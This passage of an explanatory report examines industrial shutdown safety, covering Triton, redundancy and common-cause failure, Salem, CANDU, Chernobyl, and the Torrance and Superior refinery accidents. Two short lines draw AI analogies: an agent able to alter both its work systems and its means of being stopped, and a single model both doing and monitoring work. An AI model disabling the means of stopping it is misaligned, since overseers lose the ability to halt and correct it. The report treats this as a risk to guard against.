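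A better argument for integrated systems is based on safety. The Association points out that buying from two suppliers gives people some assurance of independence, because different teams designed the equipment. But the two products may contain the same processor or software library. A supplier of an integrated system has to address shared faults explicitly, typically by building differences into the hardware and software, and an outside body certifies the result. Some integrated systems also have better diagnostics, so they detect more of their own faults.

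Some shared parts can also be made harmless. The Association mentions "black channel" communication, in which the safety devices treat the network between them as untrustworthy. Each message carries a sequence number and an error-detecting code, and must arrive within a set time. If a message is late or damaged, the receiver goes to its safe state. A network fault can stop production, but it is very unlikely to make the receiver accept a false reading.

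The certificate covers the product, however, and many of the remaining risks come from the people who use it. The Association warns that the same person or team may engineer, modify and maintain both halves of an integrated system, and recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. Those measures reduce the saving. In a common system, control code that changes often may run on the same processor as safety code that should hardly change, which makes it harder for the owner to demonstrate their independence. Control Engineering gives a more ordinary example, in which someone working on the control program accidentally changes a safety function.

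Integrated systems with separate logic units seem defensible if the owner also keeps the teams and access rights separate. The case for putting control and shutdown in one logic unit is weaker. A plant can get much of the diagnostic benefit by comparing readings over a one-way link, and the savings shrink once everything that could affect a safety function has to meet safety requirements. The Association accepts that a common design may have advantages in some circumstances, but says it may need significant additional organisational and technical measures.

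### Triton: an attack on the shutdown system

In August 2017, attackers targeted the shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software later named Triton. Giles (2019) says in *MIT Technology Review* that the software let them take over the plant's safety instrumented systems. The plant's safety controllers were separate devices, but attackers could still reach them remotely.

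At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the Petro Rabigh complex offline, according to E&E News's *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019). The engineers in the control room had seen nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that malware had tried to reprogram a safety controller, and the system shut the plant down safely when a check on its code failed. The subsequent investigation uncovered the malware.

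The attackers probably did not intend the trip. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes the security company FireEye, which judged with moderate confidence that they were developing a way to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant inadvertently. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* argues that attackers who only wanted a shutdown could have caused one more easily through the control system. Attacking the safety system makes more sense if the aim is to prevent a safe shutdown.

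The fail-safe response worked partly because the attackers made a mistake. If their changes had passed the check, the plant would have kept running normally with its protection disabled, perhaps for months, just as it would with a rusted shutdown valve.

Triton also showed that the usual argument for separation covers only accidents. If the control system and the shutdown system share no parts, they should rarely fail together by chance. But an attacker who can reach both can make them fail together on purpose, for example by disabling the trip and then using the control system to overheat a vessel. An AI agent that could alter both the systems it works on and the means of stopping it would pose the same problem.

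Whether one attacker can gain access to both systems therefore matters more for security than how many parts the systems share. The Association notes that cyber risk rises with integration, and that a common design puts control and safety in a single security zone. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 already suggested that plants might need to disconnect programming panels from the shutdown system during normal operation, though that clause dealt with panel failures rather than attacks. A spring-loaded relief valve has no program to alter, so it could still protect a vessel after an attacker had compromised both electronic systems.

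## Redundancy, diversity and common-cause failure

A shutdown system that shares nothing with the control system can still develop hidden faults. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means installing more than one channel that can do the same job. A channel is a complete path from a sensor, through the logic, to the device that stops the plant.

Two identical channels may share a flaw that lets a single cause disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shared causes sharply reduce the value of redundancy. The main defence is diversity, which means using channels that do the same job by different means.

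### One channel and its proof test

Suppose a channel develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of L per hour. A dangerous fault would prevent a trip, and a hidden one stays unnoticed until somebody tests the channel. Every T hours, technicians run a proof test, in which they simulate a dangerous condition, check that the whole channel responds, and repair anything that doesn't.

Just after a test, the channel works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is about L × t, provided that number is small. The chance rises in a straight line from zero to LT and returns to zero at the next test. Since a demand can come at any moment, the probability of failure on demand is the average over the interval:

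one channel: LT / 2

If L is one in a million per hour and T is one year (8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0044, or one failure in roughly 230 demands.

Testing more often reduces this in proportion. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared and the NRC published in June 2026, reproduces older estimates for the processors in a reactor's digital safety system. The failure probability is 0.00086 if staff check for faults every 31 days and 0.000014 if they check every 12 hours. Both the interval and the probability shrink by a factor of about 60.

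The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose it misses one in ten, perhaps because technicians feed the channel an electrical signal instead of heating the sensor. The missed faults accumulate until someone replaces the equipment. If that takes 20 years, they add

0.1 × 0.000001 per hour × 175,200 hours / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The channel is now almost three times as likely to fail on demand, and repeating the same test more often would barely help.

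IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, calls its four reliability classes safety integrity levels. For rarely used functions they are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The single channel falls in level 2, or in level 1 with the imperfect test. Meeting the numerical target isn't enough to qualify for a level, because the standard also sets requirements for how people design and check the equipment.

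### Two channels and their shared failures

Now add a second channel, either of which can trip the plant. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is (Lt)², and the average over the interval is

two independent channels: (LT)² / 3

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000026, or one failure in 39,000 demands, which falls in level 4. It is somewhat higher than the square of the single-channel figure because each channel is most likely to have failed just before its yearly test, and both are tested at the same time. Testing them six months apart would reduce it to about 0.000016.

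Real channels are not fully independent. The same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or both channels may contain relays from the same bad batch. Let b be the fraction of failures that disable both channels at once. Such failures behave like those of a single channel, so they add

shared failures: bLT / 2

If b is 10%, this adds about 0.00044, for a total of about 0.00046, which puts the pair in level 3. The second channel cuts the probability of failure by a factor of about ten, whereas the calculation for independent channels gave a factor of 170. About 95% of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a third identical channel would barely change the result in this model. Testing a single channel every month would give about 0.00037, slightly better than the pair with yearly tests.

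The value of b is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and it is hard to measure. The NRC study quotes a Norwegian offshore handbook that puts it at 7% for ordinary industrial controllers, 5% for programmable safety systems and 3% for hardwired ones. These values are based partly on expert judgement.

### Voting and spurious trips

A plant with several channels needs a rule for when they disagree. If either of two channels can trip the plant, one can still do so when the other is dead, but a false signal from either one stops production. If both must agree, false signals rarely stop the plant, but one dead channel blocks a real trip. Many plants therefore use three channels and trip when any two signal a trip. This rule, called two-out-of-three voting, tolerates one dead channel or one false signal.

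The following comparison uses the earlier numbers, including 10% shared failures, and three more assumptions: each channel gives a false trip signal once in ten years, 10% of these false signals have shared causes, and staff repair a faulty channel within a day.

| Channels needed for a trip | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.0044 | one in 10 years |
| 1 of 2 | 0.00046 | one in about 5 years |
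| 2 of 2 | 0.0083 | one in about 100 years |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00050 | one in about 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting protects almost as well as one-out-of-two and causes about a twentieth as many spurious trips. The table slightly overstates its protection, because the simple model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. The Norwegian handbook doubles the shared-failure term for two-out-of-three voting to account for causes that disable only two of the three channels. This raises the failure probability to about 0.0009, which is still within level 3.

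Voting also makes testing easier. Technicians can put one channel into its tripped state while they work on it, and either of the other two can then complete the trip.

Spurious trips leave the plant in its safe state, but each one interrupts production and leads to another risky start-up. Staff who see many false trips can also reasonably learn to suspect the instruments first. In the reaction-vessel example from the discussion of layers of protection, a real demand came about once in a hundred years, so a spurious trip every five years would mean 20 false trips for every real one.

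A system that trips too readily can give less protection than one with a slightly worse calculated reliability, because operators under pressure to keep the plant running may raise the trip setting, add a delay or bypass the channel. A bypass left on for one week a year adds a failure probability about 40 times that calculated for the one-out-of-two pair.

### Salem, 1983

In February 1983, a redundant trip system failed twice in four days at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The current that held up the control rods passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. According to the NRC's description of the sister unit, each breaker was supposed to open when the protection system cut the voltage to a coil inside it, a design known as de-energise-to-trip.

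On February 22, the reactor was starting up at 20% power when an electrical supply failed during a switchover and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The NRC reports that operators tripped the reactor by hand three seconds later because of the falling water level. Control room indications and computer data showed that the automatic trip had failed, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* says workers did not realize this and restarted the plant.

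On February 25, during another start-up, both breakers again failed to open. This time about 30 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor by hand, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01*.

The latches in the breakers' triggers had stuck, which the NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The electrical design was fail-safe, but removing the voltage could not free a stuck latch. The second breaker didn't help because it had the same kind of latch with the same wear.

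The manual trip stopped the reactor because it used a different device from the fail-safe one, which had jammed. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* explains that the manual trip acted through shunt relays, which are energise-to-trip devices that use current to open the breaker.

Plants had already reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed, and these were warnings. A fault that keeps appearing in identical devices probably has a cause that could disable both. But when only one breaker fails, there is no immediate consequence, and the failure can look like proof that redundancy works. The events of February 22 also amounted to a proof test, which the breakers failed, but nobody noticed.

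The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* records that the owners proposed to test each breaker's coil trigger every 31 days. Engineers also gave the automatic trip a second way to open the breakers, which works by energizing a device.

In data from American plants between 1984 and 1995, which the NRC study reproduces, the coil trigger failed on about 4 demands in 10,000 and the shunt trigger on about 3 in 10,000. If those failures are independent, both triggers should fail together only about once in seven million demands. Yet the estimate for a complete breaker is about one failure in 65,000 demands, because almost all breaker failures come from the moving parts that both triggers rely on.

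### The two shutdown systems of CANDU reactors

Designers of Canada's CANDU reactors apply diversity to the whole shutdown system. Canadian standards require at least two separate, independent and diverse means of shutdown, and the IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* describes how the designers provide them.

One shutdown system releases neutron-absorbing rods, which gravity and springs drive into the core from above. The other uses helium to inject a neutron-absorbing solution of gadolinium nitrate from the side into the moderator, the heavy water that slows neutrons so that they cause more fission. Damage that jammed the rods would not necessarily block the liquid. Either system alone can shut down the reactor in every accident that the design must cover.

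Each shutdown system has its own sensors, power supplies and three channels. The trip computers come from different manufacturers and run programs in different languages, and separate teams write and check the software. The Darlington plant near Toronto, in operation since the early 1990s, was the first in the world to have two fully computerized shutdown systems.

The two systems even use different voting rules. In the rod system, a channel votes for a trip when any of its measurements passes its limit, so high pressure on one channel and low flow on another count as two votes. In the poison system, the same measurement must pass its limit on two channels. This makes the poison system harder to set off by mistake, which is useful because operators must remove the poison before restarting the reactor.

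The target for each system is to be unavailable less than a thousandth of the time, and the target for both being unavailable at once is a millionth. Two systems that only just met their own targets would meet the joint target only if their failures were completely independent, so any shared causes have to be offset by each system doing better than its own target. If 1% of the failures in one system also disabled the other, both would be unavailable at once for about ten times as long as the target allows. The operating record is far too short to show directly that the shared fraction is small enough.

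Designers therefore have to argue from the differences between the systems, and each difference protects against particular mistakes. Using computers from two makers protects against a faulty processor design, but it doesn't help if both design teams work from the same mistaken description of how an accident unfolds. Using different measurements to detect the accident, or different actions to stop it, protects better against that mistake.

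The IAEA cautions against relying too much on separate design teams, because designers tend to make similar errors. It also cites a study in which faults often came from misunderstanding the plant's basic design requirements, and such misunderstandings can affect even diverse systems at the same time.

At Sizewell B in Britain, the main protection system uses computers, but the secondary system, in service since 1995, uses simple electronics and magnetic logic. The plant's designers therefore didn't have to show that two computer programs were sufficiently different.

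### Why software is a special case

The formulas for redundant channels treat failures as random events, which suits parts that wear out. But a programming error is in every copy of a program from the start. It may have no effect for years, until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. Every copy that receives those inputs then fails in the same way.

According to the NRC study, analysts often set b, the share of failures that affect all channels at once, to 100% for identical programs doing the same job. On that assumption, a second channel gives no protection against errors in the program. The same problem arises if an AI company uses one model both to do the work and to monitor it. Proof tests help little because they mostly repeat conditions the designers have already thought of.

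American regulators have worried about common-cause failures since the 1960s, but digital protection systems made them more pressing. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy on common-cause failures in these systems. Applicants had to analyse each possible common-cause failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one. The backup could be of lower grade than the main system if it was good enough for the job. The control room also needed separate displays and controls so that operators could perform critical safety functions manually.

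The NRC's staff proposed relaxing the policy in 2022. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the agency's executive director for operations, argued that applicants should be able to use risk analysis to show that a diverse automatic backup was unnecessary. But Dorman also wrote that there was too little experience to reliably estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not accept a claim that good design had made the failure improbable. Applicants would have to assume a pessimistic probability and show that the added risk to the plant was still acceptable.

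The commissioners approved the change in May 2023, with edits. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, applicants may show that a common-cause failure can be prevented, that its effects can be managed or that it adds little risk. Applicants must provide a diverse backup if the failure is significant and their other measures are inadequate.

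The commissioners allowed more flexibility on manual controls than their staff had proposed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had wanted to apply risk analysis to the manual control requirement as well, which Dorman had called impractical. The final policy lets applicants propose a different approach if the plant is comparably safe.

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells reviewers how to apply the policy. It warns that most digital systems are too complex to test fully, and that redundant parts are vulnerable if they have identical designs or software, or connections with unidentified effects. It also acknowledges that one solution may not suit every system. The NRC's proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would require designers to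 address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function, but would let them choose among methods.

### The case against more diversity

The industry objects that a second system creates new problems. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) argues that diverse systems address only some sources of common-cause failure. It adds that they make the plant more complex, cost more to operate and maintain, and draw resources away from work that matters more for safety. The Institute would use diversity only where an engineering analysis supports it.

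The IAEA, which is outside the industry, also warns that too many diverse features can increase the risk of spurious actions and complicate operating procedures, which leads to human error.

The Institute also points out that the average estimated frequency of reactor-core damage in the United States fell tenfold between 1992 and 2020, and presents this as a benefit of concentrating on the largest risks. But the 1993 diversity policy was in force for almost all of that period, so the improvement is weak evidence on whether plants could safely operate with less diversity.

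### What the operating data can show

For the NRC's 2026 study, the Idaho researchers searched the event reports that American nuclear plants filed from 2016 to 2023. Of 1,580 reports, 43 involved failures of digital instruments and controls, 23 of them in hardware and 20 in software. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. Turbine and feedwater controls accounted for about 40% of the digital events, and the reactor protection system for about 7%.

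Digital events grew from 1.4% of all reports in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023. This fourfold increase overstates any deterioration, because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144 and plants were installing more digital equipment. The yearly number of digital events never exceeded eight.

A broader industry database contained 636 possible digital events from 1997 to 2023. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with some counted in both groups. The database gives no known cause for 88.5% of the hardware failures and 61.2% of the software failures, so it is a poor guide to how often redundant channels fail for a shared reason.

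The most relevant evidence comes from an earlier study, summarized in the NRC report, by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. The study examined 49 digital events in safety systems from 1987 to 2006 and found none in which a common-cause failure had disabled a whole system. But 27 of the 49 involved a defect in more than one redundant channel. In one case, a flaw in a self-testing feature could have blocked the signals for emergency cooling under certain conditions, though operators could have started the cooling by hand.

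Supporters of diversity can cite the 27 shared defects, and critics can cite the absence of system-wide failures, but neither number gives a probability of failure on demand because the databases don't record how often the software had to act. Safety systems also face few real demands. As a rule of thumb, if a system works on n demands in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Even if all 340 unexpected trips had been successful demands on digital protection systems, we could be 95% confident only that the failure probability was below about 0.009, which is barely good enough for level 2. Supporting a claim of one failure in ten thousand demands would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

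The record therefore can't show that a diverse backup is unnecessary, but it suggests the backup can sometimes be simple. At Salem, operators stopped the reactor with a separate manual trip, and manual action would also have been the remedy for the self-testing flaw. A few independent switches and displays add little complexity, so the industry's objection applies mainly to a second automatic system. But a manual backup works only if people notice the failure and have time to act. The Salem operators had about 30 seconds during a start-up. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that the same breaker failure at full power could have caused a very serious accident. For events that develop too quickly for people to act, the diverse backup may have to be automatic.

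## Controlled shutdown and emergency shutdown

A reliable shutdown system can still cause an accident if it stops the plant in the wrong way. In a controlled shutdown, people or automatic equipment stop the plant in a planned order, with power and control still available. An emergency shutdown stops the plant immediately, putting speed before order. A fast-moving danger may leave no time for a controlled shutdown, but an abrupt stop can release energy or material that the running plant was containing.

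### Stop categories for machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A manual from the motor maker JVL sets them out:

- Category 0 removes power from the machine's motors and other moving parts at once. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then removes it.
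- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Escalators have a similar pair of stops. A "glide stop" brings the steps to rest gently within about a metre and a half, while the emergency stop acts immediately and can injure riders (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

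Some machines stop faster when the motor brakes them than when the power is cut. A heavy centrifuge without a mechanical brake may spin for minutes after its motor loses power, although the motor could have slowed it in seconds. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of a machine's working area while it coasts. Cutting the power can also create a danger, for example when a crane's electromagnet drops its load.

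According to JVL, an emergency stop must override all other functions and must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. It can be a controlled stop, as long as the power goes off at the end. If a timer cuts the power whether or not the machine has stopped, a faulty control system can delay the stop only by the length of the timer. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for an industrial robot controller, gives a delay of about one second. If the controlled braking failed, an arm moving at two metres per second could travel two metres in that time, so the designer has to decide whether anybody might be standing within that distance.

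### A planned reactor shutdown and a scram

The machinery standard doesn't cover reactors, but the same distinctions are useful there. The times below are rough figures for a large pressurized water reactor.

For a planned shutdown, operators agree on a time with the grid controller and lower the turbine's output in steps. They add boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to the coolant and gradually insert control rods so that the reactor's power falls with the turbine's. After several hours, the reactor may be at 15% of full power. The operators switch the plant's pumps from its own generator to the outside grid and check the new supply while the old one is still running. They then disconnect the generator and insert the remaining rods, which ends the chain reaction. Cooling the reactor from about 290 °C to below 100 °C usually takes at least several more hours, because rapid cooling would strain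 the thick steel vessel.

In a scram, the rods fall within two or three seconds, and the power from fission drops almost at once to less than about a tenth of its former level. The turbine's steam valves close quickly, and other valves send the steam to a condenser or into the air. The pumps switch automatically to another electricity supply, which nobody has checked first. Operators then confirm that each action has worked. If the reactor needs to be cold, they cool it gradually, as they would after a planned shutdown.

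In the machinery standard's terms, the control rods make a category 0 stop, but the cooling system has to keep working.

The sudden changes stress equipment, and any of them can go wrong. The first of the two Salem failures began when an electrical supply failed during a switchover. But designers plan for scrams, and none of the roughly 340 unexpected trips at American reactors between 2016 and 2023 damaged a reactor core. Because a needless scram is so much less serious than a missed one, the protection system can act at once without evaluating a slower alternative.

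### Shutdown levels on an offshore platform

An oil and gas platform has many separate hazards, and its crew often lives on board. Its designers therefore provide several levels of shutdown, from one piece of equipment to the whole installation. Companies use different names and numbers, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Level | Typical cause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unit shutdown | Too much liquid in one vessel | That vessel or machine stops |
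| Process shutdown | High pressure in shared equipment | All oil and gas processing stops, but the power supply stays on |
| Emergency shutdown | Confirmed fire or gas leak | Valves close off the wells and pipelines, power goes off to equipment that could ignite gas, and the platform may send its gas to the flare |
| Abandon-platform shutdown | Decision to evacuate | Nearly everything stops except battery-powered equipment such as emergency lights and radios |

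Each level also triggers the ones above it in the table.

A partial stop is often safer than a total one because the crew depends on the platform for light, ventilation and communications. A blackout over a minor fault would make it harder to deal with the fault or to leave. A partial stop also puts less equipment through shutdown and restart, when accidents are more likely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) cites studies in which a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spent less than 10% of its time in start-ups, shutdowns and similar transitions, but about half of major incidents happened then. These figures imply that the hourly rate of major incidents was roughly nine times as high as in normal running, or more.

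However, the rest of the plant has to cope without the part that stopped. If a gas compressor trips while the wells keep flowing, pressure builds up behind it. The shutdown logic has to reduce the flow or divert the gas to the flare, and move to the next shutdown level if the pressure keeps rising.

### Chernobyl: an emergency stop that added power

At Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, an emergency shutdown could speed up the chain reaction for the first few seconds. On April 26, 1986, operators were already shutting down the reactor for planned maintenance and were testing its turbine generator at low power.

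The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and boiling water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so replacing it with graphite or steam can speed up the chain reaction. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes a length of graphite, called a displacer, that hung below the neutron-absorbing part of most control rods and kept water out of the channel when operators withdrew the rod. With the rod fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above it in the channel and another 1.25 metres below.

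A scram signal sent the rod and its graphite displacer down together. The absorbing part of the rod entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there, while the displacer pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom sped up until the absorbing part arrived.

The scram's overall effect depended on where in the core the neutrons were. Chan and Dastur (1989) calculated in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000* that the scram would slow the reaction if the neutrons were concentrated in the middle. If there were fewer in the middle than towards the top and bottom, which happens when the two ends behave almost like separate reactors, the scram would initially speed the reaction up.

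Two more features made the problem worse. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in because water in their narrow channels slowed them. The reactor also had a positive void coefficient at the time, so more steam in the core strengthened the chain reaction. Extra power boiled more water, and the steam increased the power further.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the trip button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later. If the rods moved at a steady speed, they would have travelled about 1.2 metres by then, roughly the depth of the water below the displacers. The operating log next records severe shocks and the rods stopping before they reached the bottom.

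Experts still disagree about what started the surge. One explanation is the scram effect, and another is that the cooling-water pumps were slowing down as part of the test and boiling spread up from the bottom of the core. In that case the surge might have happened without the scram, but the rods would still have been too slow and might have made it worse.

The operators could not easily tell that a scram would be dangerous. The IAEA notes that at low power, with the in-core systems switched off, the operators had to rely on detectors outside the core, which could not show how the neutrons were distributed within it. The system that estimated how much the inserted rods were holding back the reaction took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and its instruments were about 50 metres from the control desk.

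### Torrance: a partial stop without limits

The refinery accidents at Torrance and Superior each involved a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. A hot powdered catalyst circulates between two vessels. In the reactor it mixes with oil vapour, and in the regenerator air burns off the carbon that has collected on it. Pressure differences and the moving powder normally keep the air and the flammable vapour apart.

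When the circulation stops, steam has to take over as the barrier. It fills the reactor at a higher pressure than both the regenerator on one side, which contains air, and the main column on the other, which contains hydrocarbons and separates the products.

On February 16, 2015, strong vibrations in a turbine triggered the automatic shutdown of a unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. The control system cut off the oil, closed the valves between the reactor and the regenerator, stopped the main air blower and sent steam into the reactor. ExxonMobil called this standby condition "Safe Park", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017). Hydrocarbons remained in the main column, and the electrostatic precipitator stayed on. The precipitator removes dust from the exhaust gas with electrically charged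 plates, which produce sparks in normal use.

ExxonMobil relied on two barriers to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air and the sparks: steam pressure in the reactor and a layer of powder on top of a closed valve. But six years of use had eroded the valve, and the powder leaked through it within minutes. Managers wanted to inspect the turbine without shutting down the whole unit, so they reused a special procedure from 2012. That procedure required at least 0.9 tonnes of steam an hour, and nobody checked whether that would be enough in 2015.

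On the morning of February 18, steam escaping from an open pipe joint kept maintenance workers from fitting a metal plate to isolate the turbine. A supervisor ordered the steam reduced, and by 7:16 the flow through the reactor's inlet pipe had fallen from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4. This was well above the written minimum, but the reactor pressure was too low, and hydrocarbons flowed back from the main column, through the worn valve and towards the precipitator. A supervisor's personal gas alarm sounded at 8:07, and several more alarms followed at about 8:40. Operators raised the steam flow to about 16 tonnes an hour, but the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

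Four contractors sought first aid, and a large piece of debris landed near tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the company should have measured the pressure difference between the reactor and the main column, and set a limit at which the unit had to shut down fully. The partial stop was more dangerous than a full shutdown here because it left fuel and a source of ignition in place while workers opened the equipment. In January 2021 the Board accepted ExxonMobil's response to its recommendation for written procedures for every operating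 mode (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2021).

### Superior: a planned shutdown in the wrong order

The cracking unit at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded during a planned shutdown for maintenance, which took place about once every five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduces the order recommended by the company that licensed the process. In simplified form, it is:

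1. Divert the oil from the reactor and send in more steam.
2. Lower the regenerator's pressure until it is slightly below the reactor's, so that the steam separates air from hydrocarbons.
3. Feed a small flow of gas, such as natural gas, into the main column, which also helps to sweep out stray oxygen.
4. Turn off the compressors that draw gas from the column as the reactor stops producing it.
5. Stop the powder's circulation and empty the reactor into the regenerator.
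6. Cool the regenerator with air for several hours, and meanwhile drain the main column and clear it with steam.
7. Fit a metal plate between the reactor and the main column before opening any equipment.

Superior's procedure reversed the second step by telling operators to keep the regenerator at the higher pressure. Following it on April 26, 2018, they stopped the oil at about 5:40 a.m. and by 5:48 had signaled both valves between the vessels to close. These valves are never gas-tight, and five years of use had badly eroded one of them. Over the next four hours, air flowed from the regenerator into the reactor and on to the main column. A compressor that was still running pushed the air into vessels containing flammable gas. Two of those vessels exploded at 9:58, about two hours before the crew expected to fit the plate.

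Debris punctured a tank of hot asphalt, which spilled and caught fire. The accident injured 36 people and caused about $550 million in property damage, and the city evacuated 2,507 residents.

Neither process engineers nor outside experts had done a technical review of the procedure in at least 25 years. The operator was shutting down the unit for the first time. He had learned from Torrance to turn off the precipitator early, and did so at about 5:30. But the refinery's staff had not recognized that air could also flow the other way, into the hydrocarbons.

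A possible warning came before 8:00, when oxygen readings rose from 3% to 6% at boilers that burned gas from the refinery's shared supply. The boiler operator called a technician to check the instruments, and the readings later returned to normal. The Board calculated that a leak of just 0.2% of the air entering the regenerator could have been enough to create an explosive mixture.

### Choosing the kind of stop

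A designer needs to estimate how quickly the danger will cause harm and how much damage an abrupt stop would do by itself. An emergency shutdown is the better choice when

chance of harm in the extra time a controlled stop takes × size of that harm > expected damage from stopping abruptly

Suppose a gas leak has a 1% chance of igniting in each minute that a plant keeps running, and a controlled shutdown takes 20 minutes longer than an emergency one. The extra time adds about an 18% chance of a fire. If the emergency shutdown has a 2% chance of causing an equally bad accident elsewhere in the plant, it is clearly better. But if the leak has only a 0.05% chance of igniting per minute, the extra time adds about a 1% chance of a fire, and the controlled shutdown is better. The two are about equally risky at 0.1% per minute.

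The accidents show how such an estimate can be wrong. At Chernobyl, the damage from an abrupt stop depended on the state of the reactor, so a single figure for all conditions would have been misleading. Designers have to find the states in which a stop is dangerous, and either change the stop or keep the plant out of those states. Torrance shows that the estimate must include each condition in which the plant may pause and the limits for remaining there. At Superior, the controlled shutdown was dangerous because its steps were wrong, and taking more time only let in more air.

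Estimates of how much harm an abrupt stop does and how fast a danger develops are both uncertain. Engineers can improve the first by testing an abrupt stop at a time they choose, but they often learn about the second only from accidents. This is a reason to spend money on making emergency shutdown nearly harmless, as reactor designers have done with the scram, because the choice between controlled and emergency shutdown then depends less on guessing the speed of the danger. However, a test can miss a danger that arises only under other conditions. A successful scram with the neutrons concentrated in the middle of an RBMK core would not have revealed the danger that existed at Chernobyl.

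In some systems, the kind of stop depends on the situation. Perez explains that on current trains in Britain, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. But passengers may not know that their alarm has worked. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers who had pulled the alarm saw no response. About thirteen people climbed out onto the track.

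When it is unclear how fast a danger is developing, a controlled shutdown with a deadline is a reasonable compromise. The plant begins to shut down in the planned order, and an emergency shutdown takes over if a critical reading passes its limit or the time runs out. The emergency shutdown must therefore be safe to start at any stage of the controlled one.

### Who may order a plant to stop in the United States

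Federal workplace rules for hazardous chemical processes require written procedures for both normal and emergency shutdown. The rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", according to Perez, whereas company management normally decides the timing of a planned shutdown. Other employees have the right to refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. The Supreme Court upheld this right in 1980 in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*.

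Refusing work doesn't stop the plant. At Torrance, maintenance workers stayed away from escaping steam for their own safety, and the supervisor responded by cutting the steam that was holding back the hydrocarbons.

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a rule that lets any refinery employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The rule took effect in October 2017, more than two years after the Torrance explosion.

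Government officials usually have to act more slowly. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, but informs the employer and the workers and may recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. The order must let the people needed for a safe and orderly stop remain at work, so in practice the court orders a controlled shutdown. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court first is not practicable.

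At Torrance, the explosion came about an hour and a half after the cut in steam. A court order would probably have come too late, so the people at the refinery had to make any decision to shut down the unit. Giving more people the authority to stop a machine doesn't guarantee that someone will use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a Boston-area station, where anyone could press the marked stop button. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

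## What goes on after the stop: decay heat and other residual processes

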